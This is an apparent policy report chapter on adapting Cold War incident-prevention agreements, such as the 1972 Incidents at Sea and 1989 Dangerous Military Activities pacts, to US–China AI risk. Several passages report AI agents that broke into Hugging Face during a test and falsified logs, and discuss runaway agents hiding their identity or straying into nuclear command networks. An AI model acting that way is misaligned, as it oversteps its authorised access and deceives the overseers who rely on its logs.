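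Neither government has an obvious host for an AI message center, and the main candidates each lack something. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* notes that both governments are still recruiting experts and suggests starting with a working group that exchanges information that is easy to share.

| Candidate host | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US State Department's existing center | A 24-hour watch and long practice with notices | AI engineers and a link to Beijing |
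| US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Knowledge of models and contacts with the companies | A night watch and a role in crises |
| US National Security Agency | Technical skill, and a federal program of voluntary model testing | Credibility in Beijing, which would read every message as coming from spies |
| Chinese foreign ministry | Authority to deal with foreign governments | Engineers and direct access to network operators |
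| CNCERT, China's computer emergency team | Daily work on network attacks and contacts abroad | Authority to speak for the government in a crisis |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Its own tests for extreme risks from AI models | Any government role in emergencies |

The State Department's center is the best American choice, with Commerce Department engineers on call. In China, CNCERT would probably handle the notices better than the foreign ministry. The Norwegian rocket incident shows the risk of leaving a technical notice with diplomats. If Beijing insists on the foreign ministry, the agreement should require it to copy each notice to network defenders immediately. The two countries don't need to choose the same kind of agency, since the State Department has worked with Russia's defense ministry for decades.

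A center staffed around the clock also needs about five people per seat, because covering the week's 168 hours takes at least four people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for leave and training. A center with three seats, for a watch officer, a translator and an engineer who can read logs, would therefore need about 15 people. The joint center in Moscow was to have had 16 Americans. The engineer matters most, because a nuclear watch officer can pass on coordinates without understanding rocketry, but somebody has to judge whether server logs show a runaway agent or an ordinary hacker.

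The equipment should not depend on the networks it is used to report on. Agents that can falsify logs, as those at Hugging Face did, might also read or alter a government's outgoing messages. The 1987 design is still useful because it uses dedicated circuits and keys delivered by diplomatic bag.

### Formats and routine messages

An incident notice should consist mostly of numbered fields, each with a few permitted answers. The field on authorization, for example, could allow only "authorized", "not authorized" and "not yet known". An operator can send those answers as codes, which leaves little for a translator under pressure to get wrong. Free text, where governments worry about saying too much, could wait for a senior official. The table gives a possible set of messages, with the deadlines from the draft based on the 1971 agreement.

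| Message | Timing | Who can release it |
|---|---|---|
| Line test | Every two hours | Operator |
| Technical bulletin on new software flaws and hostile addresses | Weekly | Engineer |
| Notice of a large test in which AI agents can reach the open internet | 72 hours before | Watch officer |
| Incident notice, coded fields only | Within 24 hours of the government learning of it | Watch officer |
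| Answer to a question about an unexplained intrusion | Within 12 hours | Watch officer, after checking with engineers |
| Drill | Monthly | Both centers together |

The notice of an agent test could borrow from the submarine rule and leave out which model is being tested and why. Like a launch notice, it could stay valid for a few days if the test is delayed.

To avoid a repeat of the false alarm of November 1979, a drill message should carry a mark that no real notice can carry and should go through a separate terminal. For real emergencies, Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest a special crisis format that the receiving system flags at once, so that the message doesn't sit in a pile of bulletins.

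The content of the bulletins will be contentious. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives and used to work at the Pentagon, told a conference in November 2026 that American negotiators should be careful about what they get in return for what they share, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two countries could safely start with software flaws that vendors have already published. They could then share methods for testing models, where the Carnegie Endowment wants them to begin with tests for extreme risks. Counting messages would be a poor check on fairness. The United States sent about a third more New START notices than it received in 2022, perhaps only because it had more movements to report.

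### Too few notices to stay in practice

The notices governments are now considering would not keep such a center busy. Bessent's plan covers only serious incidents, and even the two OpenAI break-ins of 2026 might not have required a message to Beijing. If two real notices a year passed between the countries and five crews shared the watch, each crew would handle one about every two and a half years, and many people would leave the job without ever handling one. By comparison, five crews at the State Department's center would have handled about 1,000 messages each in 2022.

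Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first emergency. If the center relied on two real notices a year, a broken link could go unnoticed for months. Testing the line every two hours would reveal the fault within hours, but it would give only the operators practice. Monthly drills would give each crew two or three chances a year to translate a difficult notice, question it and wake somebody senior.

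Beijing may not agree to any of this. Gottemoeller and Zhukov observe that the Chinese government is not used to routine communication without constant oversight by its leaders. Preauthorized formats might make such communication easier to accept, because the leadership would approve the codes once and junior staff could send nothing else. Beijing already exchanges military data with Russia and its Central Asian neighbors under agreements from the 1990s, so it has some experience with the practice.

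If China accepts only incident notices, a new stand-alone center would be a mistake, because its staff would have almost nothing to do and the good ones would leave. The two governments should instead give the job to offices already busy with other messages, as Washington and Moscow did with cyber incidents in 2013. The two sides hardly used that cyber link, but the staff at each end still knew how to operate the equipment because they handled other messages.

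## Rules for forces that meet: the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

A message center lets one government explain an event to another, but it is little use to two captains whose ships are fifty feet apart and closing. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote rules of conduct for such captains in the Incidents at Sea Agreement. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet navy, signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

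### Two collisions in two days

On 9 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer began shadowing the American aircraft carrier USS Hornet in the Sea of Japan. American destroyers tried to keep it away by "shouldering", or steering so close to another ship that it must turn aside or collide. The destroyer USS Walker took over on the morning of 10 May. Over the next two hours an observer counted fourteen Soviet approaches within 100 yards, two within 50 feet, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016). The Walker and the Soviet destroyer then scraped along each other for about a minute. The next afternoon the Walker collided with another Soviet destroyer, leaving holes above the waterline in both ships. Nobody seems to have been hurt either time.

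Each side thought it could prove that the other had collided on purpose. The Walker's captain noted that the second Soviet ship flashed him an accusation within two minutes of the collision, too soon, he believed, for anyone to have written it afterward. Gorshkov told the newspaper Izvestia that the Walker had lowered its fenders before it struck. American sources call the first Soviet ship the Besslednyi, but Streifer and Sabitov (2020) argue in *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*, from a Soviet captain's memoir, that it was his ship, the Veskii. Each crew also accused the other of breaking the international rules of the road, so the lack of a rulebook was not the whole problem.

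Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested that American captains get guidance on protecting their ships, including with weapons. Gorshkov called him irresponsible and asked readers to imagine warships that opened fire whenever they collided. Washington proposed talks in March 1968. That May a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying close to the carrier USS Essex several times, and its whole crew died. Moscow did not answer until November 1970, the day after the British carrier Ark Royal hit a Soviet destroyer that had cut across its path. Two Soviet sailors died in the collision. The timing suggests that the deaths changed minds in Moscow, though officials may already have been preparing a reply.

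The Soviet navy had another reason to want a deal. Pedrozo (2012) points out in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* that the agreement gave the navy of a traditional land power its own relationship with the US Navy, which the Soviet army did not have. President Nixon's planned trip to Moscow then gave the negotiators a deadline.

### What captains and pilots had to do

The agreement requires ships to stay well clear of each other and not to hinder the other navy's formations, especially when ships are launching aircraft or refueling. A ship spying on another must stay far enough away not to endanger it or hamper its movements. Crews may not aim weapons at the other side's ships in a mock attack, launch objects toward them or light up their bridges. Ships in sight of each other use agreed signals to show what they are doing, and ships exercising with submerged submarines must signal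 that too. Pilots must approach ships with caution and may not perform aerobatics over them. Each government also gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of any action that could endanger ships or aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The rule on formations probably did the most to end duels like the Walker's. A Soviet destroyer could still follow and watch a carrier but could no longer try to break up flight operations, so American destroyers had less reason to block it, and a captain who backed off lost nothing. The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang, in *Beyond Competition*, argues that the agreement only changed the form of the confrontation and did not ease tension between the two countries. That is fair, but a risk-reduction agreement doesn't have to ease tension.

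The agreement sets no fixed minimum distance between the two sides' forces. Soviet negotiators wanted one, but the Americans refused. The United States also insisted on having no rules for encounters between submarines, according to the reference entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. This was presumably because a submarine cannot signal its presence without giving away its position.

At their first review meeting, the two navies saw a need to cover non-military ships as well. In a protocol of 22 May 1973, each side promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's non-military ships. The protocol protected merchant ships and trawlers from the navies but did not regulate how the trawlers behaved.

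### Why the annual review survived bad years

Under the agreement, the navies report incidents through the naval attachés at their embassies, and delegations meet once a year to review them. The meeting nearly lapsed in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days against the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea, and two more incidents followed. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, objected that Moscow could call the delay a breach and demand a renegotiation, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow two weeks later but declined the usual lavish hospitality.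 This offended their hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

That remark helps explain why the review lasted. The naval officers who ran it had a professional interest in keeping their crews alive, whatever their governments were quarreling about. They also kept it confidential. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler describes a stamp that restricted the American papers to American and Soviet readers. He quotes a US diplomat who heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and would be punished, which the admiral could hardly have said in front of reporters.

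The reviews also changed what crews did. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, it stopped, and that the US Navy had changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Political disputes could still delay the reviews. In 1985 the United States postponed the review from May to November after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany.

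### How far incidents fell

Pedrozo gives the clearest figures, with incidents falling from about 100 a year before the agreement to 40 two years after it took effect. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) also reports a substantial drop over the first decade but gives no numbers. In 1985 Lehman said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

The agreement may not have caused all of the 60% drop. It came in the middle of détente, when Moscow had political reasons to behave better at sea. American involvement in Vietnam was also ending, and in 1967 some US officials had thought the Walker collisions were revenge for American aircraft buzzing Soviet ships on their way to North Vietnam. Fewer encounters could also explain the drop. If a thousand encounters produced a hundred incidents before 1972 and four hundred produced forty afterward, captains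 were no more careful, but nobody seems to have published the number of encounters. The incident counts may be unreliable as well, since officers decided what counted as an incident and secrecy hid much of the Soviet side. Streifer and Sabitov cite a 1989 study of naval accidents in which many hundreds of Soviet cases could not be dated because of that secrecy.

The October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbors is better evidence. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, and no serious incident occurred between them. Neither a shortage of encounters nor friendly relations can explain that, but fear of nuclear war might, so the agreement probably deserves only part of the credit.

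In February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the USS Caron and USS Yorktown in the Black Sea. The American ships were there to dispute Moscow's rule that foreign warships needed permission to pass through waters it claimed as its own. The 1972 agreement applied to the high seas, so it could not settle whether the ships had a right to be in those waters. The two governments settled that in September 1989, when Moscow accepted that all warships have a right of innocent passage through territorial waters without permission.

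### The American and Chinese copies

The United States and China have borrowed most of the 1972 text, in pieces.

| Date | Arrangement | What it took from the 1972 agreement | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Regular, confidential talks on safety | A shared set of signals |
| April 2014 | Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, among 21 navies | Ship-to-ship signals | Legal force, and coastguards |
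| November 2014 | Memorandum on air and maritime encounters | The ban on simulated attacks, and rules for ships that meet | Legal force, coastguards, and rules for aircraft that meet |
| September 2015 | Annex to the memorandum | Rules for aircraft that meet | Legal force |

Dangerous encounters continued nonetheless. On 21 December 2022 a Chinese J-11 fighter flew within meters of an American RC-135 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. In his Brookings memo, Doshi calls the US–China arrangements less binding, detailed and effective than their US–Soviet model. The Japan Times' *Despite agreements, risks linger* (2015) adds that they contain exceptions and that the two sides sometimes interpret them differently.

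More detail would not fix the main weakness, which is that Washington and Beijing disagree about where foreign militaries may operate. A country controls fishing and other resources in its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from its coast. Washington holds that foreign militaries may operate and spy there freely, while Beijing claims the right to forbid it. Rules for passing safely don't help much when one side thinks the other should not be there, as in the Black Sea in 1988.

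Much of the harassment also came from ships that a navy-to-navy agreement does not cover. In March 2009, two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the cable that the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable was towing, then halted in front of the ship, forcing it to make an emergency stop. Chinese government vessels directed them, but the warships nearby took no part. Pedrozo concludes that an incidents-at-sea agreement would not have prevented this. Doshi proposes extending the existing rules to China's coastguard and maritime militia, the fishing crews that work for the state.

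The annual talks with China have been easier to interrupt than the Soviet ones. They stopped after December 2021 and resumed only in April 2024, according to Clark's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. Winkler suggests one reason is that Warner and Gorshkov signed the 1972 agreement on behalf of their governments, whereas the Chinese arrangements are between defense ministries, and China's leaders can order their ministry to break off contact. He would therefore have the presidents sign the next agreement. The talks have continued since 2024, most recently in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026, according to The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*.

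### The trouble with the name

Beijing has disliked the label "incidents at sea" because it invites comparison with the Cold War and casts China as the new Soviet Union. Winkler, who advised the American delegation that negotiated the 1998 agreement, says the Americans also kept the phrase out of the title, because they wanted a friendlier relationship than the one they had had with Moscow. Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, was still making that argument in 2011. Pedrozo added that such a deal would wrongly treat the Chinese navy, which then had no aircraft carrier, as an equal. Both objections have weakened since. Doshi thought by 2020 that the relationship was already so hostile, and China's military so strong, that Beijing had little left to fear from the comparison.

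### Zhou Bo's case for the Soviet model

Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in China's military now at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is one of the best-known Chinese advocates of the US–Soviet example. In *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, he credits the professionalism of American and Soviet officers with keeping two bitter enemies out of a nuclear war. He wants the US and Chinese militaries to build similar habits in cyberspace, outer space and AI. He acknowledges that the existing talks are deadlocked. When Americans ask Chinese ships to keep a safe distance, he writes, the Chinese reply is "You are safest when you stay away." He also concedes that Washington and Moscow had an easier task, because clear spheres of influence kept their forces apart.

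In Chan's *Would a Cold War-style agreement help prevent China-US tensions from escalating?*, a former US defense official who had managed relations with China's military was skeptical, saying the level of tension undermines the comparison with the Cold War. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who was about to take over US forces in the Pacific, raised a more specific objection in 2023. He believed Chinese crews had orders to be aggressive so that American forces would leave, and a rule against accidents does little to prevent deliberate risk-taking.

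But the Soviet captains of 1967 were probably under orders to harass too, and Moscow signed anyway after the tactic had led to the deaths of Soviet sailors. Similarly, after a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with an American EP-3 spy plane in April 2001, Pedrozo writes, Chinese pilots made their interceptions much more safely for years. Zhou's proposal therefore depends less on good relations than on whether Beijing thinks harassment does it more harm than good.

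### Ships and aircraft without crews

*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes the closest AI version of the 1972 agreement, an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for uncrewed military vehicles, mainly at sea and in the air. States would agree on rules of the road, share information about deployments in disputed areas and perhaps set up a hotline. They could also mark each vehicle to show how autonomous it is and declare some areas off-limits. CNAS notes that a foreign navy cannot inspect a drone's software but can see whether the drone keeps its distance.

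A distance rule would need numbers, which the 1972 negotiators avoided. The minimum safe distance *d* is roughly

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{link}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{turn}})$$

where *v* is the speed at which two vehicles approach each other and the times are for the signal to reach an operator, for someone to decide and for the vehicle to turn. Two drone boats that meet head-on at 30 knots each close at about 31 meters a second. If the link takes 2 seconds, the operator 20 and the turn 10, they need about a kilometer. A boat that decides by itself in one second needs only about 340 meters. A captain who meets one would want to know which kind it is, so a marking should show whether a person has to approve each move. That would be clearer than a general "level of autonomy", which CNAS admits is often murky.

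Pedrozo fears that Beijing would use any fixed distance to push American patrols away from its coast. A minimum distance between two moving vehicles would be harder to misuse this way than a distance from land, but a swarm of small drones could still surround a ship and use the required distance to block its path. So the rule would also need the 1972 ban on hindering formations. CNAS's suggestion of closing other countries' exclusive economic zones to autonomous vehicles is riskier, because it would give Beijing, at least for drones, much of what it has long demanded.

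CNAS says that even without an agreement, a state could announce that its drones will fire only if fired at first. If every state did so, no state would have a reason to shoot. But this would work only if the drones recognized attacks correctly. If each drone mistook something harmless for an attack once in 10,000 meetings, and two rivals' drones met 1,000 times a year, with one drone from each side, a false alarm would start an exchange of fire about once every five years. A person should therefore approve the first shot, at least in peacetime.

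Governments would also be tempted to break the rules. Before the First World War, the law required warships to stop merchant ships and ensure their crews' safety before sinking them. Submarines that surfaced to do this became easy targets, and the rule collapsed. Showing a light and broadcasting its identity would do a patrol boat little harm but might make a spy drone useless.

Annual reviews might work better for drones than they did for crews, because a navy that accepts a complaint can change the software on all its drones instead of promising to punish one pilot, as a Soviet admiral could.

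### Agents with no flag and no right of way

Software agents are a much harder case. Both navies had a right to be on the high seas, so their agreement only had to regulate how they behaved there. But almost every computer belongs to somebody. An American agent has no right to be inside a Chinese ministry's network, and Beijing would accept only a rule that kept such agents out entirely. That may be the right rule for networks that control military forces. Both governments spy on other networks, however, and neither is likely to promise to stop.

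AI agents do meet legitimately on the public internet, where they read websites, place orders and use online services, so a rule of the road is conceivable there. An agent's operator could register a cryptographic key in a public directory, and the agent would sign each request with it. Any website could then check who was responsible for the agent, as a flag shows which country is responsible for a ship. The nearest equivalent to the duty to keep clear of other ships would be a duty to stop at a barrier, such as a rejected password, instead of looking for a way around it. The website's owner would be allowed to block the agent but not to attack the computer it came from. The ban on simulated attacks might become a ban on probing foreign systems for weaknesses, since the target cannot tell a probe from preparation for an attack.

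These rules would suit well-behaved commercial agents, which are not the main worry. Nobody would have given the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test an identifier for use on the open internet. Since they falsified logs, they might also have left off a signature or stolen someone else's. A warship's crew does not hide its hull number unless the captain orders it, but an agent that has escaped control may hide its identity without any government wanting it to.

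The advantage CNAS sees in rules of conduct is also much smaller in a network. Both crews saw the Walker collide, and both had cameras. When an AI agent breaks into a server, the victim sees the damage but often can't tell where the agent came from, and the agent's own government may see nothing. Agents used for spying resemble the submarines that the 1972 negotiators left out of the agreement, because both must stay hidden to do their job.

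The annual review might still carry over. Engineers from both countries could go through the past year's intrusions in private and agree on which behavior looked most like an attack, without settling who had a right to be where. As with incident reports, commercial cases would be the easiest place to start. Doshi proposed a forum of this kind for cyberspace and outer space in 2020, modeled on the maritime talks. Both governments would have to promise not to cancel meetings over unrelated disputes, and since the 2022 suspension Washington has had little reason to trust such a promise.

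## Keeping out of command networks: the 1989 Dangerous Military Activities Agreement

The 1972 agreement set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft meeting at sea, but it did not cover soldiers on land or the radio links that carried their orders. The Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which the two governments signed in Moscow on 12 June 1989, covered both. It is probably the closest Cold War precedent for a rule against hacking military command systems, although its drafters were more likely thinking about jamming.

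### A death in East Germany

On 24 March 1985 a Soviet sentry shot Arthur Nicholson, an unarmed US Army major, on a tank firing range in East Germany and left him to bleed to death, according to Military Times' *Officer remembered 30 years after Cold War killing* (2015). Nicholson belonged to the US Military Liaison Mission in Potsdam, which *The Last American Killed During the Cold War Was an Army Major* (2026) traces to an April 1947 agreement that let each side keep small military teams in the other's occupation zone. By the 1980s the teams mostly spied on their hosts, and the hosts knew it. Washington called the shooting unprovoked, while Moscow said Nicholson had been running away after illegally photographing a military installation.

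Within a week, Secretary of State George Shultz and Ambassador Dobrynin agreed that the two armies' commanders in Europe would meet to prevent more incidents, according to NZPA's *Shooting leads to talks*. The meetings turned into talks on "rules of behavior". Kolt (1985) told the director of the CIA in *Review of MLM Situation for Discussion with SECDEF* that the talks soon ran into a dispute over which areas each side had closed to the other's liaison teams. By April 1986 the two sides had an agreement, which the Pentagon and the State Department refused to discuss with the Los Angeles Times (1986). In 1988 the Soviet defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, apologized for the killing but would not compensate the family, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apologize for Killing U.S. Officer in 1985*.

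Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, met Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, while in Washington for the INF summit in December 1987. He toured American bases as Crowe's guest the following July, and they set up a working group of officers to draft rules for forces operating close together. *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities* notes that military officers had never headed such negotiations before. Akhromeyev retired in December 1988, so his successor, General Mikhail Moiseyev, signed the agreement with Crowe.

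The agreement would not have protected Nicholson, because he had gone to the firing range on purpose and East Germany was not Soviet territory. Officials said the pact covered only unintentional acts and would not have applied to the Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*. Nicholson's death mattered mainly because it led the two armies to discuss how their soldiers should behave.

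### The four activities

The agreement obliges each side to take "necessary measures" to prevent four kinds of dangerous activity by its armed forces in peacetime. The table sets out what should happen if one occurs anyway, according to the *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990).

| Activity | What the two sides do about it |
|---|---|
| Straying into the other side's national territory, by mistake or because of events beyond the crew's control | They talk by radio. The intruders leave or go to a designated place, where their hosts look after them and help them repair their equipment and depart |
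| Using a laser in a way that could injure people or damage equipment | The user tries to warn the other side first, and stops if the laser turns out to be dangerous |
| Hampering the other side's forces in a special caution area in a way that could harm them | Forces in the area stay in contact and take any further measures the governments have agreed |
| Interfering with command networks in a way that could injure people or damage equipment | The affected side may complain, and the other side must stop if it finds that it is the cause |

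A special caution area is a region that both governments designate because their forces are close together there. American officials cited the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war as an example. Either side can refuse a proposed area, or end an existing one after giving notice.

### What counts as interference

The agreement defines interference as "actions that hamper, interrupt or limit the operation of" the systems that carry signals and information for controlling troops and equipment. This includes jamming a radio link, and would include flooding a military network with traffic until orders stopped getting through. Copying messages without delaying them is not interference. It is less clear whether the definition protects missile-detection radars, since they collect information and other equipment transmits it. The 1971 duty to report signs of interference with missile warning systems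 at least partly covers that gap.

Under the agreement, interference with a command network counts as a dangerous activity only if it could injure people or damage equipment. Jamming a pilot's link to ground control in bad weather would meet this test, but disrupting an army's payroll would not.

The agreement also applies only to forces operating "in proximity" to each other. This limit mattered little in 1989, when a jammer generally had to be near its target, but a hacker can be on another continent. The rule also binds only the armed forces and their civilian employees, so it would cover a military cyber command but not a civilian spy service such as the CIA or China's Ministry of State Security.

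Simon Saradzhyan suggested in 2020 that the United States and Russia could draw on this provision in writing rules for cyberspace. They would have to drop the proximity condition and extend the duty to intelligence agencies, which carry out much of the hacking.

### Contact during an incident

Most of the procedures are for personnel at the scene. Aircraft call on 121.5 megahertz, the international emergency frequency, while ships and ground units have their own frequencies. Crews without a common language use phrases and signals from an agreed list, including a request that the other side investigate dangerous interference and stop its cause. The rules for soldiers and aircraft that stray across the border apply even if nobody has told the host country why they crossed.

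Under the agreement, troops who think a laser is endangering them must immediately try to contact the other side, while troops who detect interference "may" do so. The reason for the difference is probably secrecy, since complaining about jamming would reveal to the jammer that it is working.

Above the local level, the two military chiefs exchange information about incidents through each other's defense attachés. A Joint Military Commission meets at least once a year to discuss compliance and ways to improve safety.

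Little is known about how the agreement worked in practice, since no public record seems to describe the commission's meetings or a case in which troops used the interference procedure. It took effect in January 1990, less than two years before the Soviet Union dissolved, so it operated only briefly during the rivalry it was written for. Saradzhyan notes that Canada and Greece have similar agreements with Russia. Those agreements repeat the American text with only minor changes, according to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016). The wording was evidently easy to copy, but its reuse doesn't show whether it prevented clashes.

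### Spying on a nuclear command network

The agreement allows quiet spying on command networks, which can be dangerous when the networks are nuclear. An intruder who can read messages on a network can often change or delete them too. A Chinese engineer who finds foreign software on a server that relays launch orders can see what the software could do, but not whether its owner wants to read messages or to block the order to retaliate on the first day of a war.

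Leaders who fear the second possibility may disconnect the server and lose part of their own communications, or let lower-ranking commanders launch without waiting for orders. If the discovery comes during a confrontation over Taiwan, they may think they have to act before the network fails. In 2018 the Trump administration said that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems.

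China has particular reason to worry because its arsenal is much smaller than the American one and must survive a first strike to be of any use. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese experts already fear that AI could help an enemy find and destroy the weapons China would need to retaliate. An intrusion into China's command network would look like part of a plan to do so.

Shared systems make this worse, because an intruder can reach a nuclear network without looking for one. China's DF-26 missile, which can reach American bases on Guam, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The US military would want to locate the conventional ones, but the units that hold that information may use the same networks as nuclear units. American satellites that detect nuclear launches also track conventional missiles, so if China attacked them to stop that tracking in a regional war,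 it would also weaken the United States' warning of a nuclear strike. Either country could reduce the danger by separating its nuclear communications from the rest, but this is expensive and makes it easier for an enemy to identify what to attack.

AI agents would create many more chances for mistakes. Suppose one intrusion in 1,000 strays into a nuclear command network. An agency whose staff carry out 100 intrusions a year would cause one such accident in ten years. If AI agents let it carry out 10,000, it would cause ten a year. Agents might also stray more often than people, since an agent that finds a working password may use it without knowing which network it opens, while a person might see a missile brigade's name on the server and stop.

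### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

In September 2026 Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang each proposed rules for this danger in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson proposed that only humans be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on such systems. She reasons that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might not be able to tell any of these from an attack ordered by a human.

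Jiang proposed red lines against letting AI decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. The red line on nuclear use restates the principle that Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024, while the one on command systems goes further. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) sees a growing international consensus on the 2024 principle.

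As The Straits Times reports them, neither proposal forbids a human from ordering such an attack. The 1989 rule is stricter in that respect, because it applies whether a person or a machine caused the interference. The human-control rule would still prevent some accidents. But the victim cannot see whether a person approved the operation, and if it trusts its rival to keep the rule, it will assume that an accidental attack was ordered. A ban on all peacetime attacks on nuclear command networks, whether started by a person or a machine, would be simpler. Neither side would probably give up much by accepting it, because such an attack carries an enormous risk for very little gain.

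Jiang also wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they don't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. One military might have an officer approve a list of targets and let an agent work through it for a month, while another has an officer approve every step. Both could claim that a human was in control. Even approving every step can mean little, since an officer who handles 400 requests in an hour has nine seconds for each. A usable definition for cyber operations might require that a named person approve each entry into a protected network, know what the network is for, have time to refuse, and be able to stop the operation afterward. Jiang writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that the definition has to wait for more research on how militaries actually use AI.

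Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China has an obvious office to negotiate them, because its foreign ministry's arms control department handles both nuclear weapons and AI. In Washington, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for these issues.

### Three test cases

Suppose an American intelligence agency sends an AI agent into a Chinese missile brigade's network to copy its maintenance schedules. The agent slows nothing down, so it has not interfered under the 1989 definition. If spying isn't an "attack", the agent has broken neither Sisson's rule nor Jiang's red line. Yet Chinese engineers might mistake this intrusion for preparation for war. To cover it, an agreement would have to forbid entry into nuclear command networks for any purpose. Both governments would resist, because each wants early warning of the other's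 nuclear moves and hacking is one way to get it. It might be possible to agree on a narrower rule that let human spies still try to get in but barred any agent from entering such a network without a person's approval for that entry.

Suppose the agency sends the agent only into a shipping company, but the agent uses a stored password to enter the brigade's network and crashes a server while deleting traces of its activity. The 1989 agreement fits this case best. The interference is real but unintentional, and the Americans have to stop it quickly once they establish that they are the cause. They do not have to confess in the same message, which avoids the problem that espionage poses for a duty to report. Under the 1989 procedure, Beijing could complain, the agency could shut the agent down, and both sides could leave until later the question of what it had been doing. Beijing could infer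 who was responsible if the trouble stopped an hour after its complaint, but an American government might well prefer that to an official admission.

The word "may" in the 1989 text is a weakness here, because Beijing might say nothing rather than reveal that it had found the agent. An AI agreement could allow a complaint that names a network and a time without explaining how the victim noticed the agent.

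In the third case, a criminal group uses a stolen American model and rented servers in Virginia to break into the same network. The US armed forces are not involved, so the 1989 agreement places no duty on Washington. Sisson's rule doesn't help either, because criminals don't seek authorization. Jiang has raised a related concern that weaknesses in private companies' security could spread to nuclear facilities. An agreement would also have to require each side to investigate when the other complains, and to shut down servers on its own territory if they are the source. Shutting them down would also be better evidence of good faith than a denial.

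### Whether a rule on secret operations is worth having

One objection is that nobody can police secret operations. Inspectors cannot visit an intelligence agency to check which networks it has entered, and an agency that gets caught will deny it. A government that followed the rule might lose intelligence while its rival kept spying. The rule may also breed suspicion if one side expects the other to break it, since every unexplained fault in a command network would look like a violation.

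This is a strong argument against relying on the rule for protection, but a government can enforce the rule on its own forces without inspectors. It can write the prohibition into its orders, have lawyers review operations, and build its agents to stop and ask when they find signs of a missile unit. Doing so is in its own interest, because a runaway agent could start a nuclear crisis. The 1971 promise to maintain nuclear safeguards worked the same way.

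A rule against entering nuclear command networks can reduce false alarms but also make each remaining intrusion more alarming. Suppose China finds ten intrusions a year in its nuclear command networks, of which eight are spying, one is an accident and one is preparation for an attack. If the rule leads the United States to give up six of the eight spying intrusions, China will find four intrusions a year instead of ten, and only three of them will be false alarms, down from nine. But the chance that any given intrusion is preparation for an attack will rise from 10% to 25%.

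That is a good trade only if China can ask about an intrusion and get an answer before it decides what to do. So the complaint procedure matters at least as much as the prohibition, and the two governments should agree on them together. Under the 1989 agreement, commanders could call each other on a radio frequency both sides monitored. A Chinese officer who finds an American AI agent in a missile network has no equivalent. The AI incident channel could provide one if the governments allowed its use for military networks.

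## A body to carry out agreements: the Standing Consultative Commission

Far more is publicly known about the Standing Consultative Commission than about the officers' commission that oversaw the 1989 agreement. From 1973, American and Soviet officials used it to work out how to apply the first nuclear agreements and to question each other about possible violations. An AI agreement would probably need such a body even more, because AI models change faster than missiles did.

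### What the 1972 agreements left open

The SALT talks produced two agreements on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty confined each side's missile defenses to two areas. The Interim Agreement froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers and allowed the Soviet Union more than 740 submarine launchers only if it retired older launchers.

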